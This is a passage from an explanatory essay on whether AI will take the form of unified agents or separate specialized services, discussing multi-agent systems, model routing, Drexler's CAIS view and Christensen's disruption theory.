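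The simplest common design is one general model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, until it finishes the job. This design resembles a unified agent because the model makes the decisions, but other firms can supply the tools.

Developers also run several agents together. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic described a lead agent that splits a question into parts and hands them to other agents. With Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own research test. Part of the gain probably came from more computing, since such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In early versions, the lead agent gave short, vague instructions, and the other agents misread them or repeated each other's searches.

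Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested a larger group in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). He had 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, write a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. They shared the work easily while there were many separate failing tests to fix. When they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then found a way to let them work on different files. The episode supports Ngo's point that some tasks don't divide naturally, but also shows that a person who understands the task can sometimes divide it anyway.

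A third design, routing, sends each request to a suitable model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, software inside ChatGPT chose between a fast model and one that reasoned for longer. The Nvidia researchers who favor small models estimated, by their own judgment, that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests in three existing agents. Routing between different suppliers' specialized models is the closest of these designs to Drexler's services.

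Dubach argues in *Don't Go Monolithic; The Agent Stack Is Stratifying* that the technology that businesses use to run agents is splitting into layers, with a different winner in each. He takes his six layers from the chief executive of Glean, a company that sells one of them. A system with six layers can still rely on a single general model for every decision.

### Several agents, one model

A group of agents running on the same general model is not clearly a unified agent or a set of separate services. Each agent may have a bounded task, its own instructions and its own tools, as a service would. But the agents share all their underlying abilities, and a buyer who replaces the model changes them all at once.

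Sharing a model also weakens one of the main advantages Drexler claims for services, which is that independent systems can check each other. Suppose a drafting agent makes a mistake in 10% of contracts, and a checking agent catches 90% of mistakes. If the checker's failures are unrelated to the drafter's, 1% of contracts go out with a mistake. If both agents run on a model that cannot recognize half of those mistakes, and the checker catches 90% of the rest, 5.5% of contracts go out with a mistake.

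The post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. According to the post, the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler has since restated his view for language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. These systems can include a shared model.

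This makes his forecast more plausible but harder to test. His 2019 report even cites a translation model as evidence that AI systems divide labor, because the model's internal parts had come to specialize in different aspects of language. No customer could buy or replace those parts separately. Ngo had warned that every lobe of the human brain would count as a service unless each service must have a specific, known task. A fair test would therefore have to define a service, for example as something with a bounded goal that a buyer can replace without replacing everything else.

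### Where AI differs from disk drives

Drives made for desktop computers were too big for small portables, but the same general AI model can serve both a hospital and a law firm. Once the model is better than the law firm needs, its developer still has a reason to improve it for the hospital and can sell the law firm a cheaper version. Overshoot might then lower the price of general models without giving specialized services a chance to compete.

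AI can also help design its successors, and the disk drive, steel and excavator cases offer no precedent for this. Drexler expects separate development services to automate AI research, while Ngo expects unified agents to overtake these services by improving themselves more effectively. Automated research could strengthen Christensen's argument, because faster progress would bring overshoot sooner in jobs with fixed needs. It could also weaken the argument by giving the developer of the best general model a lead that makers of separate components never close.

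Laws and safety decisions could also determine which products reach the market. A government might require a person to approve important actions, or require separate tests of each component, and either rule could favor services even while performance fell short. Regulation could also have the opposite effect because, as Hanson notes, the fixed costs of compliance encourage large firms. Gwern accepts that rules and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to adopt them to remain. Christensen's theory is about which available products customers choose, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate of what governments and developers will allow.

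Knowing which firms will win would also not determine whether AI takes the form of unified agents or separate services. Thompson expects developers to treat AI models as interchangeable, as they do processors, which would leave Google with little advantage from making everything itself. But those interchangeable models could all be running unified agents. Danco argues that networks of businesses now disrupt incumbents, whereas Christensen wrote about individual firms. Such a network could still consist of many small companies building on one firm's general agent.
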